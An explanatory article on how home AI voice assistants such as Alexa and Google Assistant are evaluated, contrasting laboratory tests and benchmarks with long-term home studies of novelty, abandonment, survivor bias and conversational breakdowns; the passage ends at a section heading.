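# What Long-Term Home Studies of AI Assistants Reveal That Laboratory Tests Miss

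## How assistants are tested in laboratories and studied in homes

An AI assistant for the home is software that answers or acts on spoken or typed requests. It plays music, sets timers, reads out the weather, and switches lights and heating on and off. Most people use one through a smart speaker, a loudspeaker with microphones and an internet connection. Amazon launched its Echo speaker, with the assistant Alexa, in November 2014, and Google soon followed with a rival, Google Assistant. Both companies have since rebuilt these products around large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to interpret and produce language. Amazon's new version is Alexa+, and Google's *Gemini for Home* presents the Gemini model as the replacement for Google Assistant on speakers and displays.

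Researchers use laboratory tests and home studies to find out how well such assistants work. A laboratory test is short, and the tester sets the conditions. People carry out set tasks, or a program works through a list of requests with no people present. A home study follows people as they use an assistant in their own homes for their own purposes. Home studies are rarer. *From Our Lab to Their Homes* (Mahmood and Huang, 2024) cites a review that found only 21 long-running studies of voice assistants in older adults' homes. Yet a household may keep a speaker for years, and relatives and visitors who never chose it talk to it too.

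### From a spoken request to an action

Amazon's *How our scientists are making Alexa smarter* describes how the assistant's original design handles a request such as "Alexa, set a timer for ten minutes". A program on the speaker detects the wake word, "Alexa", and the audio that follows goes to Amazon's data centres. There, speech recognition turns the sound into text and detects when the person has finished talking. Language understanding then turns the text into an intent, a structured description of what the person wants, which in this case is to start a ten-minute timer. The system combines the intent with context, such as which device picked up the request and who was speaking, and selects either an action or a question to ask the person. Speech synthesis turns the reply into sound.

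Each step can fail independently. The detector can miss the wake word or react to a similar word on television. The assistant can transcribe a request perfectly but misinterpret the intent, or it can understand a request for a timer and set it on a speaker in another room.

Interpreting requests was long the step that most limited assistants. Developers of Alexa "skills", add-on programs similar to phone apps, had to list in advance the phrases people might use, and people had to remember set phrases, according to *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* (2025), a post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer. *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user tells Apple's Siri that the party is beginning and asks it to let all the guests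 in, and Siri returns web search results.

A language model makes the lists of phrases unnecessary. Developers describe their service's API, the fixed set of commands that other programs can send it, and the model selects the commands that a loosely worded request calls for. According to Amazon, Alexa+ can combine several commands, so a user can book a restaurant table and text the plan to a friend with one sentence. It can also store a person's preferences and operate websites that have no API.

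In exchange, the assistant has become less predictable. Alexa's jokes used to come from a database filled by comedy writers, and a tester had to check a stored reply only once. Amazon concedes in the same announcement that language models often give different answers to the same question and sometimes make things up. In the interview *Amazon Rethinks Alexa for the LLM Era*, Daniel Rausch, the vice-president in charge of Alexa, describes the present product as "a non-deterministic system" with more than 70 models behind it. A correct answer from this kind of system is only some evidence that it will answer the same question correctly the next day.

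Timing is also a problem, as Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in the survey *Voice Agents*. Some newer systems start to interpret speech before the person has finished. Someone who says "turn off the heating, no, only in the bedroom" may find that the heating is already off in the whole house. Xu and colleagues use the term "commitment boundary" for the point at which a provisional interpretation becomes a stored fact, a plan or a request ready to execute. They add that some recent models combine recognition, interpretation and reply in one network. Such a model can use tone of voice, which is lost in a transcript, but it gives engineers fewer intermediate outputs to check when they are looking for an error.

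### What laboratory tests measure

Word error rate scores the recognition step alone. Testers compare the machine's transcript with a correct one and compute

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of added words, and N the number of words in the correct transcript. Suppose someone says "please could you set an alarm for six fifty". A transcript that drops the first three words has an error rate of 3/9, or 33%, and the alarm still rings on time. A transcript with "fifteen" for "fifty" has an error rate of 11%, and the alarm rings 35 minutes early. Xu and colleagues make the general point: errors in names and numbers can change the whole operation, and a reported rate depends heavily on the accents, noise and subject matter of the test recordings.

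Task success is the share of assigned tasks that people complete with the assistant. Testers usually also record the time taken and the number of errors. People rate the experience afterwards on usability questionnaires. The best known, the System Usability Scale (SUS), has ten statements and gives a score from 0 to 100.

In *Beyond Words*, for example, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 49 people through an online panel and had each of them talk to three versions of an assistant. One version replied at once in a clear voice. Another waited nine seconds, spoke over background noise and behaved irritably. Participants worked through about five spoken tasks with each version and then filled in a questionnaire. Although some of them were presumably at home, this was a laboratory test because the researchers chose the assistant, the tasks and the delays.

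Ma and colleagues themselves criticise questionnaires because the last moments of a session influence the whole rating, irritation from the middle of it fades, and people soften their criticism when a researcher will read it. An older review, *The State of Speech in HCI* (2018), found that most studies of speech interfaces used questionnaires made up for the study, without adequate checks that these measured anything reliably. Scores from two such studies are hard to compare.

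A benchmark score is the share of a fixed list of test items that a system gets right, usually with no people involved. *SMH-Bench* (2026), from the appliance maker Midea and several universities, contains 1,100 requests to simulated homes, which range from small apartments to a building with 31 rooms and 135 devices. The language model GPT-5 generated the requests, and human annotators reviewed them. For a control task, the simulator checks whether the right devices end up in the right state and all the others stay as they were. The best of 13 models, Gemini-3.1-Pro, averaged 85.2%. It scored 94% on simple commands but 64% on rules that should run later, such as turning on lights when a sensor detects motion.

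Checking the final state is stricter than checking whether the model issued a valid command, because a device might reject that command. But a changed state does not prove that the person got what they wanted. For example, one of the benchmark's requests is a complaint that the dining room feels like a steamer. The benchmark checks the final state against a goal recorded in a file, with no occupant to report whether the room is still too hot.

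A benchmark's results also depend on its scoring formula. Huang and colleagues built DevFinder, a benchmark of 100 commands for which human annotators had listed the relevant devices. Its device relevance score is the number of devices the assistant names correctly minus the number it names wrongly, divided by the total number it names. As printed in the paper, the formula has no penalty for leaving out a relevant device. If the annotators list lights, music player and thermostat, an assistant that names lights, music player and oven scores (2 − 1)/3, about 0.33, while one that names only the lights scores (1 − 0)/1, a perfect 1.

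### How a home study works

Recruitment for home studies is slow. Mahmood and Huang found that flyers and mailing lists were not enough to reach older adults. They approached about ten community centres, heard back from three, and maintained a partnership with one. Participants then brought in friends and acquaintances, which made the group larger but less varied. Travel for 15 installations cost about $500, and each participant required around three hours of a researcher's time. Finding the name and password of the home's Wi-Fi could take up to half an hour of a visit.

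*Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (Mahmood, Wang and Huang, 2024) reports a four-week home study. On the first visit, a researcher obtained consent, held a short interview, placed an Echo Dot speaker where the participant wanted it, set up the accounts, and gave a tutorial with a printed copy to keep. The researchers phoned participants at the end of the first week. In the third week they added a skill that passed questions to ChatGPT, and after the fourth they held a longer exit interview.

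Researchers don't always need to visit the homes they study. For *Investigating the Day-to-Day Experiences of Users with Traumatic Brain Injury* (2023), Hu, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues mailed a speaker and a recording tablet to each of nine adults and guided them through the setup by video call. Researchers at the Lucerne University of Applied Sciences and Arts (HSLU) ran a study remotely in 2021 because of the pandemic. According to the project page, HSLU's *Phase 1*, 31 households kept a diary in a phone app for four weeks, with photos, videos, audio and notes.

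### What each instrument misses

Activity logs are the easiest data to collect, since the manufacturer already keeps them and participants can share them. They list each request as the system transcribed it, with the time and the reply, but they are poor evidence of failures. Mahmood and colleagues point out that failed requests often appear only as "Text not available" or "Unknown", and that logs typically leave out failed activations, interruptions and whatever people say afterwards. In their study, one man asked about Joe Biden's family, but Alexa transcribed his question as a request about "virus family" and answered with facts about a tropical virus. He then congratulated Alexa on answering a question he had not asked, a remark preserved only by an audio recorder.

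Researchers also have to decide which log entries count as one use. Hu and colleagues collected 8,313 log entries and joined those less than two minutes apart into 1,015 blocks of dialogue. *Screen or No Screen?* (2023), a study of speakers with and without touchscreens, grouped 4,350 requests into sessions by hand and left out the first five days, when participants were still in training. Comparing usage figures from different studies therefore requires checking what unit each study counted.

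Audio recorders fill some of these gaps. Mahmood and colleagues built a device that starts recording when it detects the blue light that shows Alexa is active, and stops ten seconds after the light goes out. It stores nothing from before the light comes on, which protects privacy but loses whatever led up to the request, as well as any call that fails to trigger the light. The tablet in the brain-injury study instead kept four minutes on either side of the wake word. Hu and colleagues could match only 373 of their 1,015 blocks (36.7%) with audio, partly because of power and software problems. One participant kept the recorder switched off, and another held back certain questions because the researchers could listen.

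Interviews and diaries include people's reasons for what they do, which logs and recordings don't. But they depend on memory and on what a person thinks is worth mentioning, so a diary is unlikely to include a request that works every morning. Politeness may also distort participants' answers more in a home study than in a laboratory, because participants and researchers get to know each other. For example, some of the participants Mahmood and Huang visited suggested hosting a graduation party for the researcher.

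Combining instruments lets researchers use each record to correct the others. *Interacting with Alexa* (2026), a case study of one user with Down syndrome, does this by lining up logs, audio and time-stamped observation notes. But more equipment can also cause more technical problems. HSLU offered households a device that monitors the speaker's network traffic. Of the 16 that agreed, four had technical trouble, one withdrew, and 11 produced data.

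Researchers also influence how much people use the assistant. In the brain-injury study, the speaker announced once a day that it was time to talk to Alexa, and after two weeks participants received a list of features to try. The Lucerne diarists had ten tasks to complete on a schedule. Such studies probably record more use than they would if researchers left participants alone.

### Ecological validity and longitudinal measurement

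Ecological validity is the degree to which a test's conditions resemble the conditions to which people apply its results. It depends on both the test and the claim being made. A benchmark of written requests has a fair amount of ecological validity for claims about how a model handles clean text, but very little for claims about how it handles a family talking over one another in a kitchen.

Setting seems to affect how closely people follow instructions. Mahmood and Huang asked older adults at home to consult an assistant about symptoms listed on a printed script. Two of the 12 kept to the script, four started with it but moved on to their own health problems, and six asked about their own health from the start. In a similar laboratory study, all 20 participants followed the script exactly. The laboratory participants were young, however, so age could explain some or all of the difference.

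A longitudinal study measures the same people or households repeatedly over time, so researchers can see what changes. One interview about five years of owning a smart speaker is not longitudinal, because it measures only once. *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists changes that a single session can miss, including early excitement that fades, learning, uses the designers never planned, and giving up the tool. It also lists what makes such studies hard to run: software needs repairs and updates partway through, participants drop out, and frequent check-ins tire people.

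A study set in a home can be short, such as an hour of set tasks in someone's living room. The evaluation of HomeLLaMA lasted longer but did not take place in homes. Huang and colleagues designed this assistant to run a small language model locally, so that most household data never leaves the home, and to build up a profile of the user's preferences. Their "Long-term Evaluation" covers 25 days of use by ten people, with 50 exchanges. Every five exchanges, the participants rated personalisation and ease of use on a five-point scale. Ratings rose steadily, and ease of use ended above 4.2.

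The evaluation is longitudinal by the definition above, since the same ten people gave ratings repeatedly. But HomeLLaMA ran on a laboratory PC, and participants used it for an average of only about 46 minutes each in total. Each exchange ended with the assistant's plan of action, so participants didn't have to live with the results, such as a bedroom temperature it had picked, and no one else in the family could object. The ratings are reasonable evidence that the profile comes closer to one user's stated wishes over fifty requests, but they provide little evidence of what living with the assistant is like. Spreading the test over 25 days probably added little that a single long afternoon would not have shown.

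Home studies also have limits. In the three described below, researchers observed people closely for about a month, and only the Lucerne researchers followed up later, with interviews.

| Study | Length | Homes | Instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmood and colleagues | 4 weeks | 15 | Activity logs, audio recorder beside the speaker, interviews at start and end |
| Hu and colleagues | About 4 weeks | 9 | Activity logs, recording tablet, weekly interviews, SUS questionnaire |
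| HSLU | 4 weeks, then follow-ups at 3 and 6 months | 31 | Diary app, weekly and follow-up interviews, network monitor (data from 11 homes) |

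## Novelty, habit and abandonment

A month is long enough for a household to get used to a smart speaker, but too short to show whether they will keep using it. In the first days people may ask for jokes, test what the assistant knows and show it to visitors. Much of this is a novelty effect, meaning a change in behaviour that happens because a thing is new and fades as people get used to it. A laboratory test with first-time users covers only this early period.

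Sales figures are a poor guide to how much people use smart speakers after buying them. Garg and Sengupta (2020), in *He Is Just Like Me*, cite an estimate that American adults owned 118 million smart speakers by early 2019. Yet the families they studied went an average of 15 weeks without using theirs.

### Why a household's commands decline

Activity logs make commands easy to count, but researchers can't tell from a falling count alone whether novelty has worn off. If a household gives 60 commands in its first week and 25 in its tenth, the drop could have other causes.

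Learning, a lasting improvement in people's ability to get what they want from the assistant, can reduce the number of commands they give. Garg and Sengupta found that children needed their parents' help with the speaker only in the first two to three months, while they learned to shorten their sentences and speak louder. If a child needs three attempts to start a song in the first week and one in the tenth, the child gives a third as many commands to hear the same amount of music.

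Habits also change the number of requests people make. A habit is an action that a familiar situation triggers with little thought, such as asking for the weather while putting on shoes. As habits form, people may stop trying other requests, so the total falls even though the remaining requests have become a fixed part of the day.

The household may also have reorganised how it uses the speaker. Five of Garg and Sengupta's 18 families set up routines, in which one spoken phrase triggers several actions. If a family replaces separate bedtime commands for the lights, the heating and the music with "good night", its weekly count of commands for that task drops from 21 to 7, even though the family depends on the assistant at least as much as before.

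A household that stops using its assistant may have abandoned it or only paused. Abandonment is lasting non-use, while a pause ends, for example when a family comes back from holiday. The logs look the same in both cases until somebody speaks to the device again.

Researchers can separate some of these explanations by looking at which commands decline. Fading novelty is the more likely cause if people ask for fewer jokes and trivia but set as many timers as before, while learning is more likely if they make fewer attempts at the same request. Installing speakers in different months also helps, because a school holiday then falls after a different number of weeks of use in each home, whereas novelty should fade after a similar number of weeks in all of them.

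### How a speaker becomes part of a household

Domestication is the process by which a household gives a technology a place, a purpose and rules. Roger Silverstone and colleagues developed the theory in the early 1990s to explain how families took in television and home computers. They divided the process into four parts. The household acquires the technology (appropriation), finds a physical spot for it, such as the kitchen counter (objectification), fits it into daily routines (incorporation), and uses it to show outsiders something about itself, for instance by demonstrating the technology to guests (conversion).

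Some of these changes barely affect the number of commands logged. HSLU quotes a participant whose family had got mobile phones off the dining table because people could "just talk to Google". A new rule about phones matters a good deal to a family, but it would add at most a few mealtime questions to the logs.

A speaker's purpose can also change. One father in Garg and Sengupta's study originally wanted a Bluetooth speaker for music. Soon after buying Google Home, the family bought many other connected devices, including lights, a fan and a security system, and he could no longer imagine managing them without voice commands. Giving up the speaker would have disrupted much of the house, so continued use in such a home is weaker evidence that people like the assistant than continued use of a speaker that only plays music.

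People adapt to the speaker too. *Joint journeys* (Hector, 2025) applies the idea of domestication to smart speakers and their users together. In one small example from Garg and Sengupta's logs, a ten-year-old asked for a song, and the speaker offered a radio mix by "Juxter". His father repeated the request for Justin Bieber with exaggerated vowels, and the boy copied his father's pronunciation.

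Part of the process happens before anyone buys a speaker. Humphry and Chesher (2021), as cited in *Beyond the Hype* (2025), call this "pre-domestication". Films had already made talking computers familiar, and manufacturers drew on this when choosing names, voices and ways of addressing their assistants. New owners therefore start with expectations, and disappointment can reduce use just as fading novelty can. Garg and Sengupta cite research by Luger and Sellen on phone assistants, in which a wide gap between expectation and reality led people to use the assistant sparingly or gradually give it up. Someone whose curiosity has faded may be content with timers and music, but a disappointed user wanted more and might come back to a better assistant.

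### What settles early and what keeps changing

People seem to decide quickly what to use an assistant for. Garg and Sengupta report that Bentley and colleagues (2018) found that household use settled after the first few days. That study covered 65,499 commands from 88 homes with Google Home, over an average of 110 days. *Music, Search, and IoT* (2019) gives the same totals for its Google Home logs, so the two studies presumably share that data and should not count as independent evidence. It adds 193,665 commands from 82 Alexa devices and interviews with 19 users. The most common categories were music, search and the control of connected devices. People can want these every day, which is consistent with habits accounting for most use. But pooled totals cannot show whether any particular home kept using its assistant.

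Garg and Sengupta studied longer records and looked at individual people. They collected 38,465 Google Home commands from 34 adults and 25 children in 18 American families, covering an average of 58 weeks per family. Google's activity history includes audio for each user profile, so they could identify who had spoken. They also interviewed parents and children separately. They requested the logs after the families had already used the devices, so they did not influence use with the reminders and scheduled tasks that some home studies give participants.

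The kinds of command most people used stayed fairly stable. Adults tried new kinds throughout the study but rarely took them up regularly, and 13 of the 29 categories accounted for 80% of adults' use. Children more often kept using the new kinds they tried. A household total can hide changes in individual use, since one person's new interest can offset another's lost one.

The amount of use was much less stable. Families averaged 37 commands a week in the weeks when they used the speaker, but every family also had at least one week without any, and one had 30 such weeks in total. Holidays, visitors, a wish to cut down on technology and loss of interest all contributed. So Bentley and colleagues could be right that people settle early on what to ask for, even if many later stop asking for weeks at a time.

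Bentley and colleagues' figures work out at roughly 47 commands per home per week, against 37 in the longer study. This difference does not show that use declines over the long term, because the studies covered different households, and the 88 homes belonged to early adopters who had bought the speaker within a year of its launch. To measure a decline, researchers need to compare the same homes at different times.

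Garg and Sengupta might also have affected the trend by excluding failed requests, the 12.65% of log entries that Google had marked as unknown and that had no audio. If people had more trouble in their first weeks, more of these entries would have come from those weeks, and excluding them would make early use look lower than it was.

### A family that stopped for half a year

One family of four in New York used its speaker for four weeks and then left it unused from week 5 to week 30. The mother said they had begun to question its usefulness and to worry that it was always listening, so they unplugged it. They later started using it again, and she told the researchers that "now, we are hooked to it".

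A 12-week study would have recorded four weeks of use and eight weeks without use, and would most likely have concluded that the family had abandoned the speaker. An exit interview would probably have strengthened this conclusion, since the parents had two good reasons for stopping. Even later phone calls might have missed the family's return to the speaker. HSLU's follow-ups at three and six months would have reached this family in about weeks 17 and 30, when the speaker was not in use.

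Statisticians call such a record right-censored, meaning that observation ends before the outcome is clear. At week 12, researchers can accurately say only that there has been "no use for eight weeks so far". To say more, they need a rule for how long a silence must last before it counts as abandonment. With an eight-week limit, they would wrongly count this family as having abandoned the assistant. With a 27-week limit, they would classify it correctly, but a study would have to run for 31 weeks to apply that limit to a home that stopped after week four.

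The case shows that people can resume use after a six-month pause, but not that they usually do. Garg and Sengupta recruited only families with a child who actively used the speaker, so a family that had unplugged it for good could not take part. Of 121 people who responded, 33 met the criteria, and in some of their households a relative refused to share logs. Families with strong privacy worries were probably more likely to refuse, and those worries were also one reason for stopping early.

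The family is also less typical than the authors suggest. They chose it to illustrate patterns they found very similar across households, but only three of the 18 families had most of their non-use soon after the first few weeks. The participants included three families that had owned a speaker for less than six months, which is too short for a gap like this one to begin and end.

It is unclear why the family started using the speaker again. The mother said they needed a while to get comfortable with it and into the habit of using it. But they had hardly used it before the gap and not at all during it, so practice alone cannot have formed the habit. Their worry about the speaker listening may have faded, or they may have found a use they had not thought of at first.

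The children's use changed again after about a year. The 13-year-old son mostly played games on the speaker until week 52, then turned to alarms, reminders, weather, music and controlling other devices. His six-year-old sister moved from games and personal questions towards music and device control. Both changes could be due to fading novelty or to the children growing up, as the girl had been about five when the family bought the speaker. In a longer study, participants have more time to change for reasons unrelated to the assistant.

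### Studies that begin with new owners

Researchers who follow households from installation avoid studying only the people who kept their speakers. In *Once a kind friend is now a thing*, Cho, Lee and Lee (2019) used 12 weeks of diaries, surveys and interviews to follow eight households that were new to Amazon Echo. They wanted to know why use declines in some homes, and describe how the assistant gradually loses its presence there. The voice interface, the speaker's physical form and its installation at home affected how people saw the assistant and what they expected of it.

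Cho and colleagues questioned people repeatedly during those 12 weeks and recorded their opinions as they changed, whereas the mother in New York had to reconstruct her family's doubts months later. But her family went without talking to its assistant for more than twice the length of the whole study, so a household that had lost interest by week 12 might still have returned. People can also keep using a speaker after it stops seeming like a friend, for example to set a timer every morning.

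In their 2026 paper *Exploring integration and use of voice assistants with older adults over time*, Grigorovich, Harris and colleagues report the first month of a six-month study. They gave 20 older adults a Google Nest Hub, a smart speaker with a screen, and trained them to use it. Before installation, all the participants expected it to be easy to use. After a month, they used it mainly for entertainment, reminders and timers, and weather forecasts. Some had trouble with speech recognition, and some had been too busy to use it as much as they had planned. Being too busy has nothing to do with the quality of the assistant, and a laboratory test would not reveal it because participants have set aside time for the test.

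Participants averaged 6.3 queries a day, with a range from 2 to 37. The abstract also reports a range of 14 to 277 queries for the month and a standard deviation of 324, which cannot both be correct. If the heaviest user averaged 37 queries a day, that person made about 1,110 of the group's roughly 3,760 queries, or 30%. If that person went on holiday for a month, the group's average would fall by almost a third even if the other 19 participants didn't change their use. Researchers need to plot each home separately, or at least report the median, to avoid mistaking such a drop for fading novelty.

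*Demystification of Technology*, by Pins, Alizadeh and colleagues, describes the longest of these projects, a three-year study of 35 households, 16 of which had never used a voice assistant at home. Three households withdrew. The researchers wanted to find out how people deal with uncertainty about what their assistants record, and they built a browser tool, CheckMyVA, that retrieves a household's stored commands and displays them on a timeline.

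Participants were keen to try the tool, and seeing their data reassured them, but only a few kept using it regularly on their own initiative. Those who came back were curious, happened to notice the icon, or wanted to find funny answers. Some looked for recordings of other people insulting the assistant and deleted them. Pins and colleagues suggest that most participants did not expect to learn anything new by looking again.

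Many participants may have checked their stored commands less often because they had already got what they needed, although the decline looks like a novelty effect. Someone who discovers that the commands are mostly timers and music has little reason to check them every week. Frequency of use is a poor measure of how useful a tool is when people need it only once, or of how useful an assistant feature is when they need it rarely, such as calling a relative after a fall.

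### Survivor bias

Survivor bias is the error of drawing conclusions about a whole group from the members who remain in it. Suppose ten homes each start at 50 commands a week. By week 12, four have stopped and the other six give 55 commands each. The weekly total has fallen from 500 to 330. The mean among active homes has risen from 50 to 55, or by 10%, but the mean over all ten has fallen from 50 to 33, or by 34%. The two are linked:

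mean over all homes = share of homes still active × mean among active homes

Here, that is 0.6 × 55 = 33.

The mean among active homes can rise even if no home increases its use. Suppose six of the ten homes give 55 commands a week from the start and the other four average 42.5, so the overall mean is again 50. If the four lighter users stop and the other six carry on unchanged, the mean among active homes rises to 55. A researcher who saw only that increase might conclude that people use their assistants more with experience.

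The mean over all homes can also be misleading. No home in the example gives 33 commands a week, because six give 55 and four give none. Researchers should report how many homes are still active along with both means. They also need to stay in contact with homes that have stopped using the speaker, since people who lose interest in it may lose interest in the study too. Researchers who drop these homes from the sample will miss any return to use like the New York family's.

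The same arithmetic applies to weeks within a home. Garg and Sengupta's weekly average of 37 commands covers only the weeks in which a family used its speaker. If a family doesn't use its speaker for 15 of 58 weeks, its average over the whole period is 37 × 43/58, or about 27 commands a week. The average of 37 is a better guide to a normal week of use, but 27 better reflects how much the family uses the speaker over a year.

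Some researchers deliberately recruit long-term users. Upadhyay and Heung (2023) interviewed ten older adults in one care community who had used Alexa for at least a year through a programme there. They wanted to know how residents learned to use the assistant, how it supported their routines and what they thought of its conversation. Experienced users are a sensible choice for these questions, but interviews with them cannot establish what share of residents stopped using Alexa, and those who stopped might have described the learning very differently.

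### Assistants built on language models

Garg and Sengupta's logs end in April 2019, when home assistants still relied on fairly rigid commands. Language models could change the pattern because they let people ask for many more kinds of help, so a household that loses interest in one use may find another. *Beyond the Hype* cites work by Ammari and colleagues (2026) on generative AI, in which people became competent through continuing negotiation with the assistant across uses such as academic work and emotional companionship. Someone might stop using an assistant for companionship but keep using it for study, and researchers would have to track each use separately to notice the change.

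Command counts are also difficult to compare between older and newer assistants. One sentence to Alexa+ can replace several commands, which lowers the count for the same work. A conversation about what to cook may raise the count by taking six exchanges where an older assistant would have read out one recipe. The number of days on which someone uses the assistant is a cruder measure but is less affected by these differences.

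Short trials are especially likely to capture novelty when researchers add a language model partway through. Participants in Mahmood and colleagues' study had at most about two weeks with the ChatGPT skill, so their reactions are evidence of older adults' first impressions of such an assistant. The New York family's first four weeks would have been a poor guide to its next year.

Market forecasts cover longer periods but don't follow individual homes. EMARKETER's *Voice assistants find their next act* predicts that by 2029 the share of internet users who use smart speakers will drop to 30.7%, while the share who use voice assistants on smartphones will rise to 48.7%. Such a drop could happen because owners abandon their speakers, because they move the same habits to their phones, or because fewer new households buy a speaker.

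## Breakdown and repair

Requests still fail in households that keep using an assistant. In a laboratory test, a failure lowers the score and the participant moves on to the next task. At home, the person still wants the song played or the alarm silenced, so they repeat the request, reword it, ask a relative to try, or give up. Researchers have recorded such attempts over four weeks to nine months, with conflicting results on whether people improve with practice.

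### Error, breakdown, repair and workaround

An error is a mistake by the assistant or the user at some step of an exchange. A breakdown is an exchange in which the assistant's response does not give the user what they wanted. Repair is what the user or the assistant does to recover, such as repeating the request or asking for a missing detail. A workaround is another way to get all or part of the result without fixing the original problem.

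Mahmood and colleagues recorded an exchange that contains all four. A 73-year-old woman who lived alone had set Alexa to remind her about her medicine. When the reminder rang, she told Alexa she had taken it. Alexa did not recognise this as an answer to the reminder (the error). It replied that it didn't know that, and the ringing continued (the breakdown). She repeated her answer with "yes" in front and then tried "Cancel medicine" (attempts at repair), but Alexa asked for the date or time of the event she wanted to delete. Saying "Cancel the alert" finally stopped the ringing.

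That last phrase was a workaround. She had wanted to tell Alexa that she had taken the medicine, but she settled for silencing the alert. If she says "Cancel the alert" straight away the next day, the log will record one successful command and no sign of the problem.

Errors don't always cause breakdowns. In a laboratory study by Mahmood, Wang and colleagues (2025), *User Interaction Patterns and Breakdowns in Conversing with LLM-Powered Voice Assistants*, a participant asked about a restaurant called Makars Mash Bar and what it served. Alexa transcribed this as a question about "makers Nascar what they deserve" and passed the text to ChatGPT, which still described the restaurant.

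A breakdown can also happen when the software does what its designers intended. Mathur, Zubatiy and colleagues (2025), in *It feels like hard work trying to talk to it*, describe a man who asked his speaker whether he had taken his heart pill that day. The assistant asked him about his medicine every day but could not look up his earlier answers, so it told him to try again.

### How often exchanges break down

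Mahmood and colleagues studied 2,552 exchanges, each a request and a response, from 19 people in 15 homes. They found errors in 632 exchanges (24.8%), and 98% of those errors led to a breakdown.

Speech recognition accounted for 154 of the errors and users' slips for 72, including 49 in which someone said "Alexis" instead of "Alexa". The other 406, almost two-thirds of the total, happened after Alexa had captured the words correctly, so better transcription would not have prevented them. In these cases, Alexa misinterpreted the request (204), could not carry it out (130), gave no response (57) or reported an unexplained fault (15).

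Success depended heavily on what people asked for:

| Request | Exchanges | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Time of day | 46 | 100% |
| Timer | 174 | 90% |
| Weather | 205 | 83% |
| Music | 324 | 79% |
| Question | 414 | 57% |
| Reminder | 251 | 49% |

The low figure for reminders is surprising for such a basic function, and it fits poorly with the researchers' own count of errors, in which 88 of the 251 reminder exchanges (35%) failed. Most of those errors (69 of 88) occurred when someone tried to stop a reminder that was already ringing, often with a polite phrase such as "Thank you" or "I got it". Questions about entertainment went wrong 29% of the time, compared with 60% for local information and 56% for health, where people are more likely to act on the answer than they are with a baseball score.

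People fixed 160 of the 632 errors (25%) on their next attempt. But each failed retry counts as another error, so one problem can add several errors to the total. If each chain of attempts counts as a single problem, there were 346 problems, and people solved the same 160, or 46%. In 108 cases they did not try again.

Alexa started the repair for only 29 of the errors, for example by asking for a missing detail, and these repairs succeeded more often than the users' own. Mahmood and colleagues recommend that assistants start repairs more often. However, 17 of the 29 followed an unfinished request, where the assistant needed only the rest of the sentence. Asking for clarification may help much less when the assistant has misunderstood the whole request.

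Mathur and colleagues studied a narrower task for longer. They designed a medication program for Google Home speakers and ran it for 20 weeks in the homes of seven pairs. One member of each pair had mild cognitive impairment, which is memory loss worse than in normal ageing but milder than in dementia. The other was a relative who helped with their care (six spouses and one daughter). At agreed times, the speaker asked whether the person with the impairment had taken their medicine. The program could handle replies such as "yes", "no" and "don't remember", and left anything else to Google's standard assistant.

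The researchers identified breakdowns in 324 of 844 exchanges, or 38%. Nearly two-thirds of these involved replies that the program had not provided for. Mathur and colleagues sorted the breakdowns into four kinds, which overlap because one exchange could fail in several ways:

- **Memory (68%).** A wife asked whether her husband had taken his medication that morning, and the assistant replied that it didn't know how to help.
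- **Explanation (43%).** A man who thought he had already taken his pills asked why the assistant was asking him now, and it repeated its question.
- **Language (39%).** The assistant used stock phrases that people found mechanical, or told them to say something "differently" without suggesting how.
- **Flow (21%).** A man said he would go and check with his wife, and the assistant offered to set a reminder.

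Memory failures, the most common kind of breakdown, can occur only after the user and the assistant have a shared history. A newly installed assistant has no record of last Tuesday's pill, so a tester running a one-hour laboratory session would have to invent a history for the participant to ask about.

Participants' questionnaire ratings barely reflected these problems. After the first four weeks, they rated the system 85.4 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale. They may well have liked the daily check-ins enough to put up with the failures. They had also taken part in the design sessions and belonged to the clinical programme that hosted the research, which could have raised their ratings.

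Participants tried to repair failed exchanges by shortening their sentences, which one caregiver described as learning to speak Google, or by announcing that they had finished talking. Many attempts failed because the program allowed so few ways for a conversation to proceed. Caregivers often had to make the repairs, and one called the assistant "another thing I have to manage". If a wife rewords her husband's answer and the smart speaker accepts it, the log records a successful exchange, although he could not have completed it alone.

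Mathur and colleagues counted any response that fell short of what people expected, including its tone, while Mahmood and colleagues looked for clear mistakes. The tasks also differed. The 38% in this study and the 25% in Mahmood and colleagues' therefore do not show that Google's speaker was worse than Amazon's.

### The same design in the laboratory and at home

Mahmood and colleagues tested the design of their ChatGPT skill in the laboratory study before they tried it in people's homes, and such paired studies are rare.

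The team recruited 20 laboratory participants, aged 19 to 57 with an average age of 26, around an American university campus. After some practice, each worked through three tasks alone in a room. They pretended to be ill and asked for advice, planned a free afternoon in Edinburgh, and debated an assistant instructed to disagree with them about whether universities should have their own police.

Mahmood and colleagues found errors in 367 of the 969 laboratory exchanges (38%), but breakdowns in only 110 (11%). Breakdowns were less common because ChatGPT could usually identify what people wanted even when Alexa cut them off, interrupted them or misheard them. It lost track of the request in only 58 of those 307 cases. The researchers checked whether ChatGPT had identified the request but not whether its answers were accurate, so a fluent but false answer about cough medicine would not have counted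 as a breakdown.

At home, 20 of the older adults' 64 exchanges with the ChatGPT skill (31%) contained errors, compared with 43% of the questions they put to ordinary Alexa. They also fixed a larger share of the errors at the next attempt with the ChatGPT skill.

But all 64 exchanges came from four of the 15 homes, mostly on or around the day the skill arrived, and nobody in the other 11 used it. One man found it "too cumbersome" to open a skill before asking a question, and called the idea of an artificial conversation "repugnant". The laboratory participants had come to talk to the assistant, so the test could measure how well conversations went but not whether anyone would start one. The 11% breakdown rate does not account for households that never opened the skill.

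The types of failure at home were also different. When Alexa captured only part of a sentence, the conversation broke down in 6 of 70 cases in the laboratory and in all three cases at home. Five more errors at home occurred when people tried to leave the skill. One woman said "nothing else, thank you", and the assistant asked what else she would like to know. She declined again, and it began another answer, which she interrupted with "Alexa, stop".

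Mahmood and colleagues attribute much of the contrast to age, since older adults may speak more slowly, pause more, and be less inclined to try again. This is plausible, but the setting, the tasks and the participants' freedom to ignore the assistant also differed. To separate these causes, the team would need to bring older adults into the laboratory or install the skill in younger people's homes. Three interrupted sentences are also too few to establish a rate.

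### Whether people learn their way round failures

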